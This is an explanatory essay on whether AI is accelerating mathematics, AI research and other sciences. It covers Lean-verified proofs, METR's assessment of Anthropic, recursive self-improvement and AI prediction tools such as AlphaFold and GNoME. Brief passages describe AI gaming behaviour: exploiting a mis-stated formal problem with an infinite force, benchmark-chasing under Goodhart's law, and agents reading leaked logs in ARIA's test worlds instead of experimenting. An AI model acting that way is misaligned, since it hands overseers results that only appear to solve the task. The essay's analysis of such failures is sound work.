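The third result concerns Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. The Millennium problem is to prove that the theory exists as rigorous mathematics and that it has a mass gap, meaning that it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI claimed to have proved only existence. It kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists assessed it.

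On 10 November the committee declared itself satisfied, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. The physicists had checked that the roughly one million lines of Lean code matched the existence problem. They did not claim to fully understand the written proof, which OpenAI had still not shared.

Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, called the proof a "very important milestone" but doubts that it will change how physicists work. The proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, and Witten thinks that ten researchers like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. This supports Amodei's view that a shortage of talented researchers holds back some discoveries. But Witten sees no comparable starting point for proving the mass gap, which he guesses is "pretty far off".

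### What does a Lean check establish?

Lean turns a mathematical statement into a precise specification and a proof into a program that meets it. For example, to prove that the square of every odd number is odd, one takes an odd number *n* = 2*k* + 1, where *k* is a whole number, and finds a whole number *m* such that *n*² = 2*m* + 1. The choice *m* = 2*k*² + 2*k* works. A small part of Lean, the kernel, checks every step of the proof against a few axioms. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages because a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another.

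A program can still make a false proof look valid. In September the security company Trail of Bits produced a short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem, described in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026). It used a Lean function for cutting up text that gave an empty result by its logical definition but returned the whole text when run as compiled code. These results contradict each other, and a contradiction can be used to prove anything. Lean's kernel was sound. The proof relied on an extra axiom that tells Lean to trust the compiler, which anyone could have spotted by listing the proof's axioms.

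The proof of the Riemann hypothesis went through much stricter checks. The hypothesis is a claim about where the zeta function equals zero. Those locations determine how far the count of prime numbers strays from its expected value. Alpöge released the proof on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean, after about six weeks of work with Claude. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), from the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified it a day later. Mathlib is Lean's main mathematics library.

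Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors. Two tools confirmed that it proved the hypothesis exactly as stated in Mathlib, a statement experts had already vetted. Several kernels then accepted the proof, including two that have themselves been proved unable to accept a false proof. The kernels checked an exported copy, so malicious code in the original files could not interfere. These checks make an error in the logic very unlikely.

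The statement being proved matters as much as the proof. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that anyone can name a complicated but unrelated formula "TheRiemannHypothesis" and prove it. Small errors are harder to notice. If a formal version of the Navier–Stokes problem omitted the requirement that the force be smooth, an AI could "solve" it by using an infinite force, and Lean would accept the proof. Someone who knows the subject has to read the statement and all the definitions behind it, though this is far less work than reading 17 million lines.

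### How much faster is mathematics moving?

The degree–diameter table gives a rough measure of the pace of progress. DeBardeleben counts 192 new records in 2026 up to 7 October, about one every day and a half, in 80 of the table's 126 entries. This is a sharp rise over earlier years and coincides with the arrival of AI-assisted systems, but he cautions that the historical log is incomplete and that the data don't show that AI caused the rise. The count also gives the same weight to a record that adds one point to a network as to one that adds a thousand. A search that improves a network in small steps is counted several times, and the changed entries average 2.4 records each.

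It is hard to know what would have happened with the famous problems without AI. On the day that Alpöge released his proof, mathematicians also learned of a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who had worked without AI. Mathematicians are still checking Masullo's draft. If the proof is correct, AI hardly changed when people learned that the hypothesis is true. The many smaller results are therefore better evidence of a speed-up, if most of them survive review, because no group of human mathematicians was about to publish hundreds of them at once.

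Mathematicians also want to know why a theorem is true. In his work on the Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge chose the approach and steered towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Then Claude "far outpaced" him, and he admits his summary of its part of the argument might make no sense. James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, was 98 or 99% certain the proof was correct but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that it came from AI.

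Understanding a proof is also useful, because mathematicians often value a famous proof mainly for methods they can use elsewhere. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has already drafted an explanation of the methods in the Riemann proof, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). AI may be able to do much of this explaining too. Later AI systems could also build on a checked theorem without anyone understanding its proof, so progress in the fully digital loop need not wait for human readers. People who want to use the new ideas in physics or engineering will probably have to wait, at least until someone can identify which of the proof's 17 million lines matter.

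## Is AI speeding up AI research, and would that carry over to other sciences?

AI R&D, the research and engineering that produces better AI systems, is an experimental science that runs almost entirely on computers. A researcher changes a training method, trains a model with it and tests the model, without waiting for cells to grow or patients to respond. But computing power limits the number of experiments. If a company sets aside 10,000 chips for research and a typical experiment needs 100 of them for a week, the company can run 100 experiments a week, however many researchers or AI agents have ideas to test.

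Unlike a biologist waiting for cells to grow, an AI researcher can often speed up the experiment itself. If a new training method gets the same result with half the computing power, the same chips can run twice as many experiments. However, an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one, so some experiments have to get bigger as the best models do. Training a new top model can also take months, and the company learns some things only at the end.

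If AI can speed up any experimental science, it should therefore speed up this one early.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR spent 11 weeks on the assessment, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and saw data that outsiders rarely see, including the scores of unreleased models, the computing power used in training, and headcount. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free access to its models.

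METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

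The confidence interval understates the uncertainty, because the estimate also depends on how one analyses the benchmarks. Other reasonable choices give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggests two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier progress may have been understated, in which case 1.9 is too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the combined figure a poor guide to Anthropic.

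Outsiders also see the acceleration less clearly in the models they can use. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, from public models alone, one could argue that there was a single jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change of pace, but that this is much harder to argue once unreleased models are included. Including them raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to about 1.9.

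### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but says this is very uncertain. If the pace has risen by 90%, AI's share would be 72 percentage points, which alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast.

Training compute, the computing power used to train models, kept growing, but its growth did not speed up, so METR is confident that it doesn't explain the acceleration. This doesn't show that AI caused the acceleration, since a company can also speed up by hiring better people or finding an unusually good idea. METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since.

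Anthropic's employees report much larger gains. Those who used its most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express. That is twice the gain they reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. The figure comes from interviews and informal Slack polls, and METR calls such reports hard to interpret.

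METR has good reasons to be careful with self-reports. In May it criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and cited research showing that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* describes the best-known evidence of this, METR's own randomised trial from early 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers chose 246 tasks from projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the programmers believed that AI had made them 20% more productive.

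AI tools have improved since then. In METR's follow-up, programmers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval: 38% less to 9% more), and newly recruited programmers took 4% less. METR thinks the true gain may be much larger, because some of the programmers and tasks that benefit most from AI may be missing from the experiment. The trial therefore can't show how far off a figure of 12 is for people using a much newer model.

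Employees could be right about the 12-fold gain even if the company's progress only doubled in speed. In the constant-elasticity function described earlier, with equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, increasing reasoning 12-fold without adding experiments makes progress 1.85 times as fast. With an elasticity of 1 and a weight of about 28% on reasoning, the same increase would double the speed of progress. METR's estimate is therefore consistent with experiments placing a hard limit on the speedup or placing none.

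### What the companies' own figures measure

Anthropic has also published a measure that doesn't depend on what employees believe. According to its essay *When AI builds itself*, a typical engineer added eight times as much code per day to the company's software in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

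Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, nevertheless thinks one can learn a lot from the figure. Kwa (2026) concludes that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone have made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive, though others at METR disagree.

To illustrate such an inference with a simplified model, suppose research output is *C*^*s* × *O*^(1 − *s*), where *C* is the amount of code, *O* is everything else a researcher does, and *s* is coding's original share of the work. With this function, researchers keep dividing their time as before. Eight times the code then multiplies output by 8^*s*, which is 2 if coding was a third of the work and 2.8 if it was half. But if the AI's code is twice as long as it needs to be, the real increase in code is only fourfold, and output is multiplied by only 1.6 or 2. The number of lines is therefore weak evidence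 of faster research unless we also know how good the code is.

By OpenAI's measure, its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October. Even if such tasks made up a researcher's whole job and the agents finished their 46% instantly, Amdahl's law would limit the speed-up to 1.85 times. The real effect could be smaller if checking the agents' work takes time, or larger if researchers start useful projects they would not otherwise have had time for.

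### Can AI do the research on its own?

So far, AI speeds up research at Anthropic mostly by assisting people. METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers described "signs of life" that suggest it could soon.

Independent case studies by Kirgis and colleagues (2026) fit this description. AI agents did the engineering on research questions that human authors had already worked on, but those authors rejected the results. Two case studies can't establish a failure rate, but they show that an agent can write the code and run the experiments without producing research that experts in the subject accept. As in the earlier evidence, the weakness seems to be research taste, and an agent that tests the wrong thing wastes computing time.

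Naam's estimates of what AI can do on real tasks are much lower, but he uses little or no Anthropic data. He says this is because the company has not released data as detailed as OpenAI's. His essay and METR's assessment therefore mostly describe different companies. They also measure different things, because agents that fail at most long internal tasks can still make the people using them more productive, and a model's benchmark scores can rise quickly as a result.

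### The missing evidence

METR wrote a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could remove any non-public information from it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR says the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

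Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He said details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster, which would increase the risks METR worries about. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He also said Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis within weeks, including where the company stands in relation to its safety policy.

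This reasoning is plausible, but an earlier report gives outsiders some reason to want to see the evidence itself. Anthropic's public report in August described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but the company also considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR said the public version understated the acceleration overall.

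The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number, but it matters because of how Anthropic manages risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR agreed with Anthropic that those models posed a low risk of catastrophe.

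Despite the redactions, readers can see METR's growth estimate and how much it varies with the method. They can see much less of the evidence for its finding that no significant bottleneck in ideas, computing power or data seems likely to stop progress in the next 12 months. METR isn't confident in that finding, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. However, METR also says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and its team disagreed about how to combine it.

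### Could the speed-up sustain itself?

If AI speeds up AI research, the research produces better AI, which can speed up the research further. People call this feedback recursive self-improvement. METR (2026) notes in a July commentary that some use the term for any such feedback, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to meet a stricter standard. Anthropic already has feedback in the broader sense. The paper by Cunningham and colleagues that METR discusses uses a series of simple models to examine whether the feedback could be strong enough for acceleration to sustain itself.

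In the idea production function, let *A* now stand for the quality of AI software, and suppose that research effort rises in proportion to *A* because AI does the research. The growth rate of *A* is then proportional to *A*^(*λ* − *β*), so progress keeps accelerating if *λ* is larger than *β* and slows down if it is smaller. Here *β* measures how quickly improvements to AI software get harder to find, and it could be very different from the 2.4 that economists use for the whole economy.

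For example, with *λ* at 0.75, each doubling of software quality makes progress 19% faster if *β* is 0.5 and 16% slower if *β* is 1. In the second case, the AI would still improve itself, and faster than it would without the feedback, but the acceleration would fade.

If research also needs experiments, the number of chips doesn't grow, and reasoning and experiments have equal weights with an elasticity of 1, then doubling the quality of the AI raises total effort by only about 41%. Even in the favourable example, each doubling would then make progress about 8% slower, so the feedback would no longer sustain itself. That would change if better software let the same chips run more experiments. Whether the loop sustains itself therefore depends partly on how much computing power experiments need and how well researchers can do without it.

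METR's estimate doesn't show whether progress is still accelerating or has settled at a faster pace, because a doubling in the rate of progress is compatible with both. Distinguishing them would take several measurements over time. AI companies also keep buying chips, so progress could keep accelerating even if software alone couldn't sustain the acceleration.

### Can researchers make up for a shortage of chips?

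Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) estimated the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power at four AI companies: OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Two versions of their model gave opposite results. In the first, which uses total computing power, the two inputs are good substitutes. In the second, which accounts for the growing size of the best AI models, they are complements, so a shortage of computing power would hold back even a very large number of AI researchers.

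The same history can support both answers. In a made-up example, computing becomes ten times cheaper relative to salaries, and companies respond by using 100 times as much of it per researcher. Because 100 is 10², the elasticity is 2, which means that companies readily replace one input with the other.

But suppose the best models also take 1,000 times as much computing to train, and researchers can learn only from experiments close to that size. Each experiment now costs 100 times as much relative to salaries, even though computing is cheaper, and the company runs a tenth as many per researcher. A 100-fold rise in price causes only a tenfold fall in use, so the elasticity is 0.5. By this measure, the company finds it hard to do without experiments.

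The disagreement is about how much researchers can learn from small models. If tests on small models reliably predict what will happen in large ones, total computing power is the right measure, and clever researchers can do a lot with a fixed supply of chips. If important effects appear only at full size, the right measure is the number of large experiments. Which case applies probably depends on the research question. A bug in training code may show up in a tiny model, while a new way to train agents for week-long tasks may not work until the model is good enough to attempt them.

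METR's result is some evidence that research can speed up without faster growth in training compute. It doesn't rule out a bottleneck in the compute used for experiments, which can grow at a different rate. If reasoning and experiment compute have equal weights and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, better reasoning alone can at most double the rate of progress. If Anthropic's pace rose four- or fivefold without a matching increase in experiments, that would be much stronger evidence against a tight bottleneck.

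### Would faster AI research help other sciences?

The essay *The Goodhart Singularity* argues that faster AI research might not help other sciences as much as people hope. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The essay imagines a self-improving data centre cut off from the world. The AI inside would get better at whatever it could measure, but would not learn to cure Alzheimer's disease.

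To improve itself, an AI needs a score that shows which of two versions is better. Inside the data centre it can measure whether a program runs faster, whether a proof is valid or how well a model predicts text, and it will keep the changes that improve these scores. But it can't find out there whether a certain drug slows memory loss in people, unless the answer already follows from its data. The AI could become extremely good at programming and still have the same wrong theory of the disease.

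A similar problem could affect the evidence on AI R&D itself. Anthropic measures progress largely with benchmarks, and METR's estimate relies on an index of them. If AI helps researchers find changes that raise benchmark scores, the index could rise faster than the models' general ability. METR lists the index's focus on checkable tasks as one reason its estimate may be too high. But METR also cites evidence that the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects, so the estimate could instead be too low.

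The best reply to the essay is that general reasoning and better learning methods do transfer. An AI doesn't need to know what causes Alzheimer's disease to get better at learning from evidence about it. If research inside the data centre produced a method that needed a tenth as many examples, biologists could use it on their own data. The ability to notice a flaw in an argument or design an experiment that distinguishes between two theories would transfer too. A company could also improve its AI on digital tasks first and then connect it to laboratories.

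This reply, like Cotra's to Narayanan, is more convincing for skills than for facts. Suppose researchers would normally follow 1,000 patients for three years to see whether a treatment slows memory loss. An AI that learned as much from 100 patients would make the study much cheaper, and researchers might be able to test ten treatments for the same money. Each study would still take three years, unless the AI also found an earlier sign that the treatment was working.

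The evidence on how well skills transfer is mixed. The sixfold rise in the best score on the Remote Labor Index suggests that models have improved at design and media work that is hard to grade automatically. But in METR's November tests, models' judgement remained poor while their checkable abilities improved exponentially. The results of Kirgis and colleagues are also discouraging, because their agents failed at open-ended research in AI, the field where transfer from programming should be easiest.

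A more direct test would use experiments that scientists have finished but not yet published. Researchers could ask successive models which of thirty compounds to make, or which of two theories a study supported, and compare the answers with the results. If models improved at these questions as fast as at programming, without special training on them, skills from AI research would be transferring well. If they improved only at programming, the essay's argument would look much stronger.

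Doubling the pace of AI research would give biologists better AI sooner, but it would not double the pace of biology, even with perfect transfer. If AI research ran at twice its old rate from 2026 to 2030, biologists would have in 2030 the system they would otherwise have had in 2034. How much they gained from having it four years early would depend on how far it could speed up or replace experiments.

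## How much can simulation and prediction replace measurement?

Scientists can avoid a slow experiment by having a computer work out what the result would be. They call this *in silico* work, after the silicon in computer chips. A reliable computed answer may take minutes instead of weeks, and adding computers can produce more answers. But the term covers three kinds of work, which go wrong for different reasons.

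### Three ways to avoid measuring

A simulation starts from known laws and calculates their consequences. Astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead this way. The main problem in other fields is the amount of computation required. Quantum mechanics describes how atoms bond, but an exact description of *n* interacting particles with two possible states each can take 2^*n* numbers. That is about 10^15 numbers for 50 particles, and more than the number of atoms in the observable universe for 300. Chemists therefore use approximations, which sometimes give wrong values for the property being studied.

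A program that learns from past measurements can make predictions without being given any scientific laws. It finds patterns in many known cases and applies them to a new one, which takes very little computation once the program is trained. Its predictions are most likely to fail when the new case is unlike the old ones.

The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, to predict the orbits of simulated planets, and then tested whether it had learned the law that produces them. All the planets obeyed Newton's law of gravity. But *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026) reports that the model produced a different, incorrect law for each planetary system. Such a model may predict the next position of a familiar planet very well, but there is little reason to trust its predictions for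 a comet on an unusual path.

The third kind is reasoning over published text, as a language model does when asked to explain a result or suggest a hypothesis. It can find new connections between published facts, but it can't look up facts that nobody has recorded.

*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) defines a discovery as a true statement that the training data does not contain. Under the assumptions of an earlier theory of why language models make things up, no learning algorithm could make discoveries. The paper instead assumes a small "frontier" of plausible conjectures among a vast number of falsehoods, and derives a limit on the ratio of discoveries to false claims. If one frontier conjecture in ten is true and the model cannot distinguish the true ones, it will produce nine false claims for every discovery, and only a proof or a measurement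 can separate them.

### Protein structure

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules, called amino acids, that folds into a particular shape. AlphaFold predicts that shape from the order of the amino acids. Determining one protein's shape in the laboratory can take years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to Kohli (2026) in *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed*. Kohli is an insider, since he runs the science programme at Google DeepMind, which built AlphaFold.

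Predicting protein structure suited AI for two reasons. First, a protein's amino acid sequence largely determines its structure. The biochemist Christian Anfinsen proposed in his 1972 Nobel lecture that the sequence fully determines it (Manyika 2026, *Introductory Notes*). Second, biologists had been measuring structures for decades and putting them in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which held about 170,000 when DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2. Even at $100,000 each, those measurements would have cost $17 billion.

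The archive also made fair tests of predictions possible. In a regular contest called CASP, teams predict structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. The first version of DeepMind's AlphaFold won in 2018 but was not accurate enough to be scientifically useful, Kohli says. In 2020, AlphaFold 2 predicted the positions of protein backbones with a median error of about one ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre), less than the width of an atom. The next best method's error was nearly three times as large.

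DeepMind has since released predictions for more than 200 million proteins, over a thousand times as many as the archive held. For many purposes, such as guessing which part of a protein is buried inside it, a biologist can now use the prediction instead of a measurement.

Other purposes need more precision. When a chemist designs a drug to fit a small pocket in a protein, an error of about 1 ångström can matter a lot. Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2024) compared predictions with X-ray data in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination*. A typical prediction differed from the measured structure by about 1.0 ångström, whereas two measurements of the same protein in different crystals differed by about 0.6. Some parts of the predictions were badly wrong even where AlphaFold's confidence score was high.

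A structure also leaves out much of what biologists want to know. Many proteins work by changing shape, and AlphaFold usually gives one shape. Kohli lists motion and function as open research questions. AlphaFold 3, from 2024, predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and other molecules. But even a perfect prediction of how a drug binds to its target would not show whether blocking that target helps a patient, which clinical trials are needed to test.

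The Innovation Growth Lab, which studies research policy, found that researchers who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40% more new experimental structures. If prediction simply replaced measurement, they would be expected to submit fewer. Early users may have been unusually productive anyway, so AlphaFold may not have caused the whole increase.

AlphaFold replaces some measurements of protein structure, but it also very likely caused some of the growth in measured structures, because its predictions make X-ray crystallography, a common way to measure them, easier. In crystallography, a detector records the brightness of the scattered X-rays but not their phases, the relative positions of their peaks and troughs. To reconstruct the structure without the phases, researchers usually need a rough guess of it to start from, which AlphaFold supplies.

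### Why weather forecasting changed so quickly

Conventional weather models are simulations that divide the atmosphere into a grid and solve the equations of fluid motion for each cell. Halving the horizontal spacing gives four times as many cells and requires time steps half as long, so it takes eight times as much computing.

Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?* that learned models such as DeepMind's GraphCast treat the weather as a statistical prediction problem and often beat conventional models without explicitly representing the physics.

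DeepMind published GraphCast, a learned weather model, in 2023. By February 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) was routinely running its own, AIFS. ECMWF reported gains of up to 20% over its physics-based model on some measures and said each forecast took about a thousandth of the energy. The United States weather agency, NOAA, followed in December 2025 with a learned model that produces a 16-day forecast in about 40 minutes, using 0.3% of the computing its conventional model needs. NOAA said the first version was worse at predicting how strong hurricanes would become.

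Forecasters could adopt these models quickly because they find out within days whether a forecast was right. A centre that issues a ten-day forecast every day gets 365 tests a year, each against worldwide observations. It can also run the new model alongside the old one for months before anybody relies on it. A biologist with a model of ageing would have to wait decades for a comparable test.

Machine-learning models now predict next week's weather from today's, but they still depend on measurement and simulation. Every forecast starts from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere, based on data from satellites, balloons and ground stations. The models also learned from about 40 years of past weather, which ECMWF had reconstructed by combining old observations with a physics-based simulation.

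Rare events are harder to predict. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) removed the strongest storms (categories 3 to 5) from a model's training data and then tested it on category 5 storms. The model greatly underestimated their strength. When the researchers removed strong storms from only one ocean basin, the model could forecast some of the strong storms there, apparently because it had learned from similar storms elsewhere. This is encouraging for prediction in general, since a new case may only have to resemble something in the data. But forecasters would also want warning of storms stronger than any on record, which no training set can include.

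### How cells respond to gene changes

Biologists would like a similar model of the cell. If a computer could predict the effect of switching a gene on or off, researchers could search for drug targets without growing so many cells. Such a model could replace a very large number of experiments, because humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which form about 200 million pairs, and the effect of changing a pair may differ between a liver cell and a neuron.

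Several groups have trained large neural networks on data from millions of single cells to predict how changing the activity of some genes affects others. *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) tested seven such models on data from an existing experiment, in which biologists had raised the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes in leukaemia cells. The models were trained on all the single-gene changes and half of the pairs, and then predicted the activity of other genes for the remaining 62 pairs. The researchers repeated the test with five random splits of the pairs.

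The models were compared with a simple rule that predicts the effect of changing two genes by adding the effects of changing each one alone. If raising gene A's activity increases the activity of some third gene by two units, and raising gene B's increases it by one, the rule predicts an increase of three for the pair. All seven models had larger errors than this rule, which uses no data on pairs. In a separate test on single genes missing from the training data, none consistently beat very simple predictions, such as the average response to all the other changes.

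Researchers disagree about how to score these tests. Most genes barely react to any given change, so a model can score well by predicting the average and missing the few reactions that matter. Miller and colleagues argued later in 2025 that deep-learning models do beat such uninformative predictions when the measure is better calibrated. If they are right, the models have learned something. But the adding-up rule is more informative than an average, so beating the average doesn't show that a model can predict how two genes interact, which is the main reason to test pairs.

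The right data can improve predictions of how cells react to genetic changes. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found that a simple model improved when it could draw on other experiments in which genes had been changed, and gained much less from data on undisturbed cells. Most of the available data comes from undisturbed cells, and even a very large collection of it is little help in predicting how cells would react to a change.

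Biologists can't track a single cell's gene activity over time, because the usual way of measuring it destroys the cell. They have to compare groups of different cells, which adds noise.

### What did GNoME discover?

GNoME, another DeepMind system, predicts which crystals are stable. It combines two of the three kinds of in silico work, because it learned to imitate quantum simulations that are too slow to run on millions of compounds. Kohli says DeepMind trained it on about 20,000 stable materials known from experiments and 28,000 from earlier computation. It proposed 2.2 million new crystals and predicted that 380,000 of them would be the most stable.

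A crystal is "stable" here if breaking up into other known compounds should not lower its energy. Suppose a crystal has an energy of −1.0 units per atom, and the lowest-energy combination of other compounds with the same elements has −0.9. The crystal counts as stable, but it would no longer qualify if someone found a new compound that lowered the alternative to −1.1. The number fell from 2.2 million to 380,000 because the first figure compares GNoME's crystals only with previously known compounds, while the second also compares them with one another.

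The calculation applies to absolute zero and doesn't show how to make the crystal. Some useful materials would also fail the test. Diamond, for example, is slightly less stable than graphite at ordinary pressure, but it changes into graphite too slowly to matter in practice. Stability by this definition is therefore useful evidence that a crystal can exist, but not a guarantee.

When DeepMind published the work in 2023, it reported that other laboratories had already made 736 of the predicted crystals. This is good evidence that many of the predictions are realistic. But those crystals are only about 0.2% of the 380,000 predicted, and the laboratories had not been following GNoME's suggestions. Kohli acknowledges that researchers still have to synthesise and test the promising candidates.

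The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, examined samples from the list and found little evidence of compounds that were novel, credible and useful. Many entries were close variants of known compounds, with one element swapped for another. Others contained scarce radioactive elements that almost nobody would use to build anything. Cheetham and Seshadri also objected to calling the crystals "materials" before anyone had shown a use for them.

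These objections seriously weaken DeepMind's estimate, repeated by Kohli, that GNoME delivered 800 years' worth of progress in one day, because DeepMind counted predicted crystals as equal to known ones. The list of predicted crystals might still save chemists a lot of time. Kohli says it includes more than 500 compounds that might conduct lithium ions, 25 times as many as researchers had reported before. A battery laboratory could reasonably start with those.

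### Could an AI have found general relativity?

In fundamental physics, the missing measurements may be infeasible. An accelerator would need collisions about 10^15 times as energetic as those at the Large Hadron Collider, the most powerful in operation, to directly probe the scale where physicists expect quantum effects on gravity to become important. Existing theories also fit most existing data very well, so the data would give a program few prediction errors to learn from.

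Zahavy (2026) argues in *LLMs can't jump* that nobody could have derived general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by looking for patterns in data. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that all objects fall at the same rate, as Newton's theory assumes. The one known anomaly was a tiny drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had tried to explain with an undiscovered planet called Vulcan. A program trained to reduce prediction errors would have had almost no errors to correct, and adding a planet would have been a simpler fix than a new theory of gravity.

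Zahavy, who works at Google DeepMind, thinks language models are good at induction (generalising from cases) and increasingly at deduction (working out what follows from assumptions). He says they lack a mechanism for abduction, the invention of a new explanation. An AI might have noticed that Newton's gravity, which acts instantly at a distance, clashed with the newer physics of fields. But it would still have had to choose new principles to resolve the clash.

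He does think deduction could have saved time. Einstein worked on general relativity from 1907 to 1915. In 1913 he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann had nearly the right equations but rejected them because of a mistaken assumption, and it took two years to recover. If an AI had caught the mistake at once, Einstein might have finished in about six years instead of eight.

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed a test at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Researchers would train an AI on human knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it could discover general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915 (El País, *El test de Einstein*, 2026). If it could, Hassabis said, "that would be AGI" (Asia Business Daily, *DeepMind CEO*).

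The test is slightly easier than it sounds, because Einstein published the idea that acceleration mimics gravity in 1907, so the training data for a model with a 1911 cutoff could include it. Einstein could also check the new theory without a new experiment, and in November 1915 he showed that it gave the right orbit for Mercury. So this is a rare case in which reasoning and old measurements were enough to develop a theory and begin testing it, although astronomers did not confirm the predicted bending of starlight until 1919.

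Early attempts have mostly failed. 张 reports that Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900 and gave it descriptions of experiments that had puzzled physicists. One was the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. One answer described light as breaking up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of photons. No answer developed this idea, and most only imitated the language of old physics.

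Such failures reveal little about the best current systems, because models trained on old text are much weaker. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes one trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. Conventional scanning software makes so many errors on old print that models learn only 30% as efficiently from its output as from human transcriptions. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. There may not be enough text from before 1911 to train a model that reasons as well as today's best systems.

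A success would also be hard to interpret, because later knowledge leaks into the training data through misdated documents and modern introductions to old books. Talkie, for example, had picked up information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for leaks with 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. It measures how unlikely the model rates each event and tests whether the model can recall it. But a model that can't recall events from before its cutoff may also fail to recall leaked ones, so a clean result can just reflect poor recall.

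An alternative is to invent a world whose laws nobody has written about. ARIA (2026), a British research funding agency, has built simulated worlds with hidden rules that AI agents have to discover by experiment. Even there, information leaked through old logs. When these were visible, some agents tried to read about previous attempts instead of running new experiments.

Shalyt and colleagues think tests of this kind could show what limits AI's progress in physics. If AI can find simple laws in invented worlds but makes no comparable advance in ours, the remaining laws of physics may be too complex or impossible to test. They also note that no AI discovery in physics has yet introduced a new principle or mathematical framework. In their view, AI can already produce new ideas, but judging which ones are worth years of effort is harder. Physicists rarely write down how they make these judgments,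 so AI has little text to learn from.

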